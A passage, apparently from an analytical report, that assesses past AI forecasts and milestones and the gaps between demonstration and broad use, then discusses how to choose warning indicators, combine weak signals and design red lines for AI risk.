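The forecasts failed most strikingly on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected the companies' combined revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the actual total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Respondents could also give a range they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. These ranges contained the true score 87 percent of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 76.5 percent for FrontierMath, but they contained the true revenue only 57.7 percent of the time.

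People who expected rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it, so they did not consistently exaggerate or understate AI's effects.

The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 percent for the same rise in autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in biological and similar weapons. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The weapons forecast may have been better than its score, because OpenAI first applied the high rating only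 as a precaution.

As in the tournament, neither side of the larger argument was more accurate over a year. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who work on scenarios of very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

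### AI 2027 and its first year

The same organisation published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a period-by-period scenario of how AI might automate programming and then become far more capable than people during 2027. The scenario includes figures so that readers can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own assessment of the first year, estimates that measurable progress moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

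That figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the results were averaged within each subject and then across subjects. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

An average also hides large differences between subjects. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could finish 80 percent of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published chart, which contained an error.

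The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously, and the authors admit that one set of them was already true when published. They overestimated the leading company's advantage, which was three to nine months in the scenario, while they estimate the real lead at two months or less.

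They then used the 65 percent figure to revise the scenario's ending. At that pace, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If slower growth in computing power and staff is taken into account, it moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the first year's pace is a guide to later stages. But revenue was ahead of the scenario while a main programming benchmark was far behind it, so there may be no single pace to project forward.

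### Scores, dates and consequences

Benchmark scores have been the easiest of these things to forecast, but only a short way ahead. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting one year ahead and had a recent trend to extend. The tournament's participants, who made their forecasts just before ChatGPT's release and looked up to three years ahead, did badly on the same kind of question. Even when a score is forecast accurately, its practical meaning can be unclear. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback, which real AI research often does not, so the correct forecast that models would pass the human baseline did not imply that they could replace researchers.

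Dates for particular achievements have been much less reliable, and the resolution criteria can also make them misleading. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 40 percent chance that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, about twice the median of the institute's expert panel. He gives only 2 percent for 2027 because the question requires acceptance by the Clay Institute, which involves a two-year wait. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 therefore cannot count before September 2028. Mayland will get an almost perfect Brier score for 2027, while anyone who was sure that AI would solve a problem by then will get a very poor score despite being right.

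Consequences are harder still to predict, partly because forecasters have less data to extrapolate and sometimes no agreed way to measure the outcome. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, but the evidence on this is conflicting. A randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower, while Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had doubled their coding speed.

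The institute's experts expected driverless taxis to provide 7.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. Mayland expected 2.2 percent, reasoning that cities and regulators would slow the cars' spread however good the software became. Waymo's weekly rides have grown about fivefold since August 2024. Even that much growth from the late-2024 share would bring driverless taxis to only about 1.4 percent of trips, so Mayland's forecast looks better so far.

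## How long the gaps were and why they differed

Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis was in effect a claim about the gap between a demonstration and broad use. The eight cases provide some evidence on such gaps, and the table uses one signpost from each.

| Signpost | Declared | Demonstrated | Hit | Deployed | Broad use | Years from demonstration to deployment | Years from demonstration to broad use |
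|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a Go champion | 1997 | 2015 | 2016 | Little demand | Little demand | None | None |
| Drive as well as a person | 2020 | 1987 | Not yet | 2020 | Not yet | 33 | At least 39 |
| Translate as well as a person | 2016 | 1954 | 2025 | By 1966 | By 2016 | At most 12 | At most 62 |
| Pass the bar exam | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | Not shown | 0 | At least 3 |
| Read scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2017 | 2017, for single diseases | By 2025 | Not yet | At most 8 | At least 9 |
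| Win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Not shown | 2 | At least 2 |
| Write 90 percent of code | 2025 | 2021 | By 2026, at Anthropic | By 2025 | Not shown | At most 4 | At least 5 |
| Reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | Not yet | 0 | At least 3 months |

Several of these dates are debatable. The first demonstrations were of easier versions of the task, such as driving on an empty motorway, translating a few dozen chosen sentences, winning a silver medal or writing a short Python program. The date for translation is 2025 if machines must do well on whole documents, but 2018 if single sentences are enough. For mathematics, deployment means researchers used AI to prove new theorems. For law, broad use would mean AI does a substantial share of legal work. Surveys of how many lawyers use AI do not measure that share.

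The table measures gaps from the demonstration because the date of a declaration depends so much on who made it. Bommarito and Katz had already seen GPT-3.5 come fairly close to passing the bar exam when they suggested that a model might soon pass, and one did less than three months later. The New York Times wrote about Go nineteen years before the demonstration.

### The unfinished cases

Only translation has clearly gone all the way from demonstration to broad use. An average of only the finished cases would usually understate the gap, because slower cases are more likely to be unfinished.

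The deployment column shows how large the error from leaving out unfinished cases can be. Its seven gaps average about eight years, using the upper limit where the exact date is uncertain. If Waymo had still not opened its service to the public, driving would be an unfinished case, and leaving it out would cut the average to about four years, even though driving's gap would be longer.

Unfinished gaps are still growing, so counting them at their present length understates them. A better method is to choose a fixed period and compare only cases at least that old. Driving, translation and scan reading were all first demonstrated more than eight years ago, and none came into broad use within eight years. The programs for law, mathematics, code and hacking have had five years at most, so it is too early to tell from them whether AI now moves from demonstration to broad use faster.

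### Four patterns

In radiology, the long gap came after AI reached the milestone. In 2017 a network outscored radiologists at finding pneumonia, but nine years later doctors still do the final reading of nearly every scan. The same is true of chess, if the 1997 win was supposed to mean that machines were close to the full range of human thought. The bar exam may follow the same pattern, at least for lawyers' jobs, but three years is too short to tell.

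In mathematics, consequences followed the milestones quickly. OpenAI's model settled a well-known conjecture in geometry ten months after the Olympiad gold medals, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months later. OpenAI's Critical rating could eventually prove to have had similarly fast consequences, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 mostly involved cheaper and weaker models.

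Most commonly, people were using AI systems before the systems reached the milestone. Hundreds of millions of people used machine translation before it matched a human translator, and millions used ChatGPT before any model passed the bar exam. Freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost some work when AI agents could have completed almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Waymo was running taxis in 14 cities while its cars still fell short of an ordinary driver. People tend to set milestones at the level of a skilled human, but customers compare a system with the alternatives available to them, and they may have none.

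Playing Go had almost no practical use, but DeepMind reused the training method for chess, shogi and formal proofs. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether a machine could work out what a word like "it" refers to in a sentence. That task also had little practical use, but the technique that beat the test was also used to build ChatGPT.

### Testing the explanations

The harm a mistake can do seems a natural explanation for the long delays in driving and radiology. A driverless car's mistake can kill someone, while a bad menu translation usually does little harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats highly consequential tasks separately for a similar reason when it estimates how fast AI will spread.

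Law does not fit the explanation that the risk of serious mistakes slows adoption. A judge can penalize a lawyer for a made-up citation, yet lawyers were using GPT-4 before the public knew that it had passed the bar exam. Mammography fits even less well, because Medicare's extra payments helped to spread computer-aided detection even though it did not help patients. The explanation works better if mistakes slow a technology only when a regulator or insurer can block it, but then the rules account for much of the difference between fields.

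Ease of checking explains only some of the differences between the gaps. It fits mathematics best, since a computer can confirm a proof in a day, and it also fits hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. But translation, the only task in the table that has clearly reached broad use, doesn't fit. Most people who use a free translation site do so because they can't read the original, so they can't check the result. Go doesn't fit either, since a win is very easy to check but led to no use.

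Programming fits this explanation only in part. Developers can run tests in minutes, but someone also has to decide whether the code is worth keeping. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output grew faster than reviewers could handle, so people reviewed a smaller share of it. Easy checking probably matters more to developers than to users, who often work without it.

Driving differs from the other cases in the cost of another copy, because each extra self-driving taxi requires another car. But a low copying cost does not guarantee fast adoption, since a program that reads X-rays costs very little to copy and still has not taken over radiologists' work. Brooks accepts that copying software costs nothing but allows 20 years or more for it to spread.

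Today's AI models are also not quite free to copy, because every use takes computing power. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks businesses used Claude for most tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and concluded that these customers were not very sensitive to price. Its data cover only Anthropic's customers, so they cannot show how many firms stayed away because of the cost.

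The need to reorganise work or change the law fits more cases than any other explanation. Driverless taxis need permits, American insurers and public health programmes expect a doctor to read each scan, and faster programming leaves more code waiting for review. People can use a translation site or a chatbot, or use AI to commit crimes, without anyone's agreement. Appel and colleagues add that a model doing complex work needs information that may be scattered among a company's files and employees, and that some firms may have to spend heavily on their data systems to collect it.

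This explanation still misses a good deal. Between 1987 and 2007, driverless cars were held back mainly because they could not drive in a city. Machine translation made slow progress after 1954 because the translations were poor, and changing the law would not have improved them. Organisations can also move quickly when a manager insists, as the company described by He and colleagues did when it doubled its developers' output in ten months. Because almost any delay involves some organisation that has not changed, supporters of this explanation can always find one to blame afterwards.

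The last explanation is that a test may cover only a small part of the job. The bar exam leaves out work with clients, a pneumonia test leaves out every other disease, and most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a programmer less than an hour. Mathematics is the clear exception, because research results came within a year of the Olympiad results. Olympiad problems take a few hours each and always have a known solution, so they cover very little of a research mathematician's work. Narrow coverage is therefore a good reason to doubt that reaching a milestone means what people say it means, but a poor guide to how many years will pass before real capability or use follows.

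The cases suggest that research is the main cause of delay before a system works well enough, and that reorganisation and law are the main causes afterwards. But with five explanations and only eight cases, nearly any theory could be made to fit. In both driving and radiology, the two slowest modern cases, mistakes are dangerous, the law requires permission and the early tests covered only part of the job, so the table cannot show which of these mattered most. Much better evidence would come from a country that let software do the final reading of scans without changing the penalties for a missed cancer.

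### Do benchmarks predict economic performance?

Developers have built benchmarks from paid work to make tests more like real jobs. These benchmarks are useful only if they measure something that ordinary benchmarks miss, and two studies from 2026 examined whether they do.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. The scores cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low effort. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid or practical work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from people in 44 occupations. The other eight benchmarks cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Zhu fixed four hypotheses before starting the analysis and reported the two that failed.

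Part of the study used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If work benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should have formed their own group, but they did not do so by the rule Zhu had set in advance. A single general factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it followed release dates closely, so newer models were mostly better at everything.

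The other part hid one work benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the remaining eleven.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of the variation in work scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% |
| Plain average of the other scores | 77% |
| Three factors estimated from the other scores | 81% |

The increase from 77 to 81 percent is small but too consistent to be chance, so the other benchmarks contain some information about work scores that averaging them loses. But this holds only for linear methods, which gave the best predictions. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better.

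Zhu's main results rest on only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The eleven predictors included the other three work benchmarks, so the study does not show how well exam-style tests alone would predict work benchmark scores. Even so, a buyer who sees a new model do well on a work benchmark learns little except that the model is recent and generally capable.

Wan and colleagues matched 4,499,105 real chatbot conversations from five public collections to the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 2,087 work activities. Comparing every conversation with every activity would have been impractical, so a search program picked out likely matches and language models checked them. The researchers inspected 50 of the final matches and found that 91 percent were correct. The method produced 50-query tests for 143 activities, or about 7 percent of the catalogue. Language models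 playing the part of workers wrote queries for the remaining activities.

Ten models took the tests, and another language model judged whether each answer was better or worse than a reference model's. Wan and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on the tests and on GDPval for 43 occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In most comparisons, the tests correlated with GDPval at least as well as a general benchmark did. Wan and colleagues estimate that their queries cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000.

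The 0.67 figure comes from the invented queries, not the 4.5 million real conversations. For 20 activities that had both kinds of test, the results agreed only moderately. The ten models did not include some of the most expensive ones. The tests also require only a single written answer, whereas GDPval requires finished work such as a legal brief. The use of AI judges is another weakness, because AI judges badly overrated agents on the Remote Labor Index.

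The two studies agree on one point, since the same model was best in 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner, as one would expect from Zhu's general factor. The main limit of both studies is that they predict scores on one benchmark from scores on others, without comparing scores with employment, pay or output. Even a benchmark that predicted GDPval perfectly could therefore be a poor guide to what happens in an office. Wan and colleagues leave the comparison with employment, pay and output to later research.

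### Are the gaps shrinking?

Brooks sees no reason why AI should reshape the economy faster than domestic electricity, commercial air travel or shipping containers, which he points out each needed more than 50 years of use at scale to do so.

Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations set the pace of adoption, but they are much more impressed by the technology, which they call transformative and expect to keep improving fast. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether trials could be made quicker and more efficient, so they treat the length of the gap as partly a matter of policy. They were announcing a new nonprofit to study such bottlenecks, so they have some interest in the bottlenecks being important.

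Other evidence suggests that AI has spread quickly. More than a billion people use it, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. According to Appel and colleagues, 40 percent of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. They also report that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. The personal computer took 20 years to reach most American homes after its mass-market launch in 1981. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also grew almost fivefold during 2025.

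Anthropic sells AI, but its figures on employees come from Gallup and its comparison with the internet comes from academic economists. If mass adoption means the number of people who use a product, chatbots reached it in less than the 20 years that Brooks's rule gives for software. Appel and colleagues note that AI runs on digital equipment people already have and that anyone who can type can use it, which is why chatbots could spread so quickly. Counting from the first personal computers, or from the first model of a neuron in 1943, gives a much longer gap.

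Brooks could also answer that using a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by U.S. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), supports him on this. It reports that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things, since a billion people can try a tool long before it does a large share of anyone's work.

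The move from demonstration to deployment has probably become faster for software that people can use through a browser. It took 33 years for driving, but no more than four for law, mathematics, code and hacking. These figures are weak evidence that AI as a whole is speeding up, because those four are all software. A system first demonstrated in 2021 also cannot have a gap of 33 years by 2026, and one still in a laboratory is unlikely to appear on a list of famous milestones. The recent cases do not yet show whether the move from deployment to broad use has become faster, because none has clearly reached broad use.

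Productivity statistics should help because they measure output rather than opinions. American output per hour outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the recent average. *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* puts growth at 2.0 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, and about half of that period came before ChatGPT.

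The figures also vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the annualised rate for that quarter alone, which implies that the three quarters before it averaged about 1.6 percent. If AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 5 percent of all working hours, and did so over three years, output per hour would rise by roughly 2.5 percent in total, or a little over 0.8 points a year. That would be a very large effect for one technology, but it is less than half the difference between the third-quarter rate and the average for the previous three quarters.

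Economists who try to isolate AI's share of productivity growth mostly find that it is small. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the effect on total productivity has been small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and workers. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, told the Chinese business news service Yicai in July 2026 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no sign of an AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025.

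Both sides should expect a small effect after four years, so none of this is strong evidence against rapid change. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen few results yet. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Average productivity across all three groups would hardly change, even if the other firms were about to catch up with the successful tenth. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

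Figures for single industries may settle the question sooner. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers, which had the least reorganising to do. If productivity speeds up similarly in hospitals, builders and law firms by about 2030, Brooks's 50 years will look far too long for AI. If the gains remain limited to the information sector, the billion users will have been a poor sign of how soon the rest of the economy would change.

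## How to choose warning indicators

A useful warning changes how likely people think an event is and comes early enough for them to act. Famous milestones have often met only one of these conditions. Deep Blue's chess win came early but was poor evidence about anything except chess. GPT-4's bar exam pass was better evidence about language models, but it came after ChatGPT had passed 100 million users.

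### How much a signpost should change the odds

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous capability is near, meaning less than three years away. Then an AI system reaches a signpost. The planner has to estimate how likely AI would be to reach it if the capability were near, and how likely if it were not. Say the estimates are 80 percent and 40 percent.

In 100 such situations, the capability would be near in 20, and AI would hit the signpost in 16 of those. In the other 80 the capability would not be near, but AI would still hit the signpost in 32. After a hit, the chance that the capability is near is therefore:

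16 ÷ (16 + 32) = 33 percent

If AI hit the signpost only 5 percent of the time when the capability was not near, the 32 false alarms would fall to 4, and the chance that the capability is near after a hit would rise to 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 80 percent.

| Chance of a hit when the capability is not near | Chance that it is near, after a hit | Chance that it is near, without a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 8% |
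| 5% | 80% | 5% |

Both indicators are equally likely to be met when the danger is present. They differ only in how easily AI can meet them when there is no danger, so anyone choosing an indicator should look hard for ways a system could meet it without being dangerous.

The calculation is quicker with odds, because a hit multiplies them by the ratio of the two estimates. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 2 (80 ÷ 40) raises the odds to 1 to 2, and a ratio of 16 (80 ÷ 5) raises them to 4 to 1. Christiano said beforehand that an Olympiad gold medal would raise the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. That doubles the odds, so Christiano treated the medal as about as informative as the weaker signpost in this example, the one with the ratio of 2.

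Nobody can measure these percentages for a real signpost, because AI reaches each one for the first time only once. People also tend to underestimate how common false alarms are, for a reason Yudkowsky gives in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. They pick tasks that seem to need real intelligence, but some don't, and AI will usually do those first. The first signpost that AI reaches on a list is therefore probably weaker evidence than it seemed when somebody wrote the list.

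### Lead time and response time

Even a signpost that never gives a false alarm is useless if it comes too late. It helps only if:

lead time > time to agree that the signpost has been hit + time to respond

Some responses take much longer than others. OpenAI took 27 days to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra and release it. Governments need far longer to prepare for large job losses because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. A signpost that gives one year's warning could be early enough for a company to add safeguards but nearly useless to a government that needs to improve unemployment insurance.

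Etzioni promised "ample time" between a canary's collapse and human-level AI, without saying how long that was. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can test the promise directly, but progress after other signposts gives some idea. In driving and radiology, people had decades or years to prepare. But GPT-4 passed the bar exam less than three months after researchers suggested that a model soon might, and in one generation OpenAI's models went from never taking over the UK institute's hardest test network to always doing so. Ample time therefore seems a fair assumption for effects that depend on vehicles, hospitals or new laws, but a much less safe one for what a model can do by itself, which is what Etzioni's off-switches and red lines were supposed to control.

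*Response to Oren Etzioni*, published as COVID-19 began to spread, found a contradiction in the promise. Etzioni had chosen canaries whose collapse would show that human-level AI was close, so he could not also count on a long wait afterward. The reply accepted most of the canaries and agreed that machines probably would not formulate their own learning problems within ten years. But it argued that preparation might take many years and so had to start before any canary collapsed. It compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund a disease-control agency until an outbreak has started.

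The reply is right about the order of events, and the odds calculation gives a rough idea of how much to do in advance. A precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking once the chance of that damage passes 10 percent. The planner in the example started at 20 percent, so there was no reason to wait for a signpost before taking that precaution. A precaution that costs half the damage is worth taking only above 50 percent, so the planner should wait for the stronger signpost, provided there will still be time to act.

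There is also some evidence about how people use the time a warning gives them. Most people who have talked to a recent chatbot would probably say that it can hold a substantive conversation, which was Etzioni's fourth canary. The AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, still disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea.

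### Is there a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues that no event short of general AI itself will persuade everyone that it is time to act. The essay ends by saying that people can either act while they are still uncertain or wait until it is too late to help much. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes this conclusion in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

Yudkowsky argues partly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. If the people who did the work could not foresee these advances, others were even less likely to. Yudkowsky adds that AI researchers judge how far off general AI is by how hard their own work feels. But companies pay them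 to work on whatever is still hard, so their work will feel just as hard as the field advances.

He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that a robot would not be able to put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and another said that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The Winograd forecast was correct, but programs reached that level only about a year after the two-year period ended.

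Yudkowsky expects warning signs, which he compares to smoke under a door, but he thinks people will always be able to explain them away. After AlphaGo's win, for example, anyone could say that Go was easier than it had looked.

The best objection comes from Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Grace argues that people don't need an alarm to act, and that even fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. A fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace's main point, which doesn't depend on these anecdotes, is that evidence usually builds up slowly and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others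 to agree. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. Public concern about climate change grew in much the same way, with no single alarm.

Events since 2017 support part of each view. No sign has ended the argument. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yudkowsky called it an obvious canary, while others wondered whether such a model could plan a wedding. But opinion has moved a great deal, although Yudkowsky expected it to stay roughly where it was until very near the end. Researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved up by thirteen years in the year that included ChatGPT's release. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

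If Grace is right, an indicator can be useful without convincing everyone. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that even a somewhat arbitrary AI indicator might work if people had trained to respond to it, just as people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have done fire drills since childhood.

### Milestones that underpin other milestones

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed a more systematic method, which they developed further in their 2021 paper. It has three steps:

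1. Experts name the milestones on the way to some large event. Organisers should ask only about what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of today's methods, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
2. The experts draw arrows from each milestone to those it would help with, discussing disagreements and voting if necessary. They can also give each arrow a strength.
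3. They pick out the canaries, which are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows and any bottlenecks.

Cremer and Whittlestone's trial involved 25 experts, including nine machine-learning researchers, five other computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers and one specialist in animal minds. They turned the limits these experts described into 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. On their map, arrows lead from flexible memory to five other milestones. One leads to planning when rewards come long after actions, because a system has to remember what it did to learn from a late reward.

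The 2020 paper identified two canaries, flexible memory and the ability to form symbol-like representations by breaking what a system perceives into separate parts that it can recombine. The 2021 paper used the same interviews and added a third, the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions. The number of canaries therefore depends on who draws the map and where they set the cut-off. Cremer and Whittlestone drew both maps themselves, so nobody has yet seen what a full group of experts would produce.

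Their map has not worked well as a warning so far. It placed symbol-like representations before grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatical sentences and prove famous theorems, but no agreed test could have shown beforehand that a model had acquired such representations. The models may have acquired them first or taken another route, but either way observers saw no warning sign before those milestones.

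The method may work better for narrower events. Cremer and Whittlestone sketch how it could apply to election manipulation. Organisers would ask people who run online political campaigns what still limits them. If the campaigners said that voters stop talking once they notice they are chatting with a bot, language experts would map the advances that could make bots more convincing. The campaigners would know the problem first-hand, and the milestones would be easier to test. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that developers could also use a good map to decide what to work on next.

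### What each kind of indicator would have shown

One way to compare indicators is to check what each would have revealed about a past event. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a good test because it brought language models to the general public.

| Indicator | Result | Timing | What an observer could have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 6 years 8 months before | Networks can learn judgement, perhaps not about language |
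| Benchmark | A model scores 90% on Winograd schemas | 3 years before | Training large models on text works |
| Usage | ChatGPT passes a million sign-ups | Within six days after | The public wants this |
| Exam | GPT-4 passes the bar exam | Over 3 months after | Models know a lot of law but may be unable to practise it |
| Incident | A judge penalises lawyers for citing invented cases | 7 months after | People already rely on models at work, sometimes carelessly |
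| Test built from paid work | First results of the Remote Labor Index | Almost 3 years after | Agents can finish very few whole jobs |

The early indicators were ambiguous, and clear evidence came only after the event. The paid-work test came last partly because nobody had built it sooner, but an earlier version would not have given a warning, because the models of 2022 would have scored close to zero. Revenue could not have predicted ChatGPT either, but AI companies' rapid revenue growth during 2025 was good evidence that customers found the products worth paying for.

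Observers can get more warning by tracking scores while models are still failing a test, as older models did on the bar exam. Spending can give an even earlier signal, since a company has to buy chips before it can train a model on them. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as more robust signals than any forecast of a particular year. But investors can be wrong, and spending doesn't show which abilities will result.

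Indicators are also less reliable when the companies they measure can influence them. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different version. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that outsiders keep secret or refresh every month.

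### Combining weak signals

Several weak indicators can add up to a strong one. In the earlier example, a hit that doubled the odds raised the planner's estimate from 20 to 33 percent. A second independent hit of the same strength would raise it to 50 percent, a third to 67 and a fourth to 80, which is the estimate the single strong signpost produced.

The indicators must be independent. If every model that does well on one benchmark also does well on the next, the second result adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 33 percent. AI benchmarks are close to this, since Zhu found that one general factor accounted for about three-quarters of their shared variation. Four benchmark records in a month are therefore much weaker evidence than one record combined with a jump in paying customers and a serious incident, because those three have more varied causes.

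A planner can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. An ambiguous early result might justify hiring people who can test models, and a clearer result later might justify restricting a release. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the kind of evidence needed also depends on the subject. Security measures should depend on what models can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and pay, as long as governments have set up the programmes beforehand.

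### Trip wires and promises

In their April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues want governments to name concrete triggers that only oblige planners to think again, and they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what they mean when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They also observe that AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

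That last observation can support the opposite conclusion. No government had promised to act when AI passed the bar exam, and unsurprisingly none did. OpenAI had committed to act when its models reached certain thresholds, and it added safeguards when they did. Another advantage of promising in advance is that people do it before they know whom the promise will inconvenience.

Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews described several difficulties with red lines. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying danger. A researcher at a leading AI company called checking compliance "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".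 Five participants clearly preferred mandatory reporting or other forms of transparency.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also shows that a company can cancel a promise it has made only to itself. Transparency does not solve this problem, because no one has to act on a report. A reasonable compromise would be to make the first response automatic but minor and reversible, such as a short delay while outside experts test the model, and to leave larger decisions to people who have seen the test results. A regulator or a contract should enforce the delay, so the company cannot drop it when a rival is ahead.

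### Rewriting a flawed signpost

Any warning indicator needs criteria for deciding whether it has been met. Second Thoughts proposes that a good milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the world, directly measure the ability of interest, and be impossible to meet in a way that defeats its purpose. As an example of a milestone met in such a way, it cites a 1984 book by a program called Racter. People found the book interesting only because a computer had written it.

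Real work is a better test than an exam, but the work available can change as AI improves. Suppose the milestone is the share of open jobs on a freelance site that AI can do. Once AI can do a job cheaply, clients stop posting it, so the share stays close to zero however good AI becomes. A fixed set of past jobs avoids this problem, although the answers may eventually leak into training data.

Etzioni said his "canary" for driving, a warning indicator, would be triggered when cars reached human-level driving. That short description leaves a lot unspecified. The numbers in the version below are only examples.

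| What Etzioni left open | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
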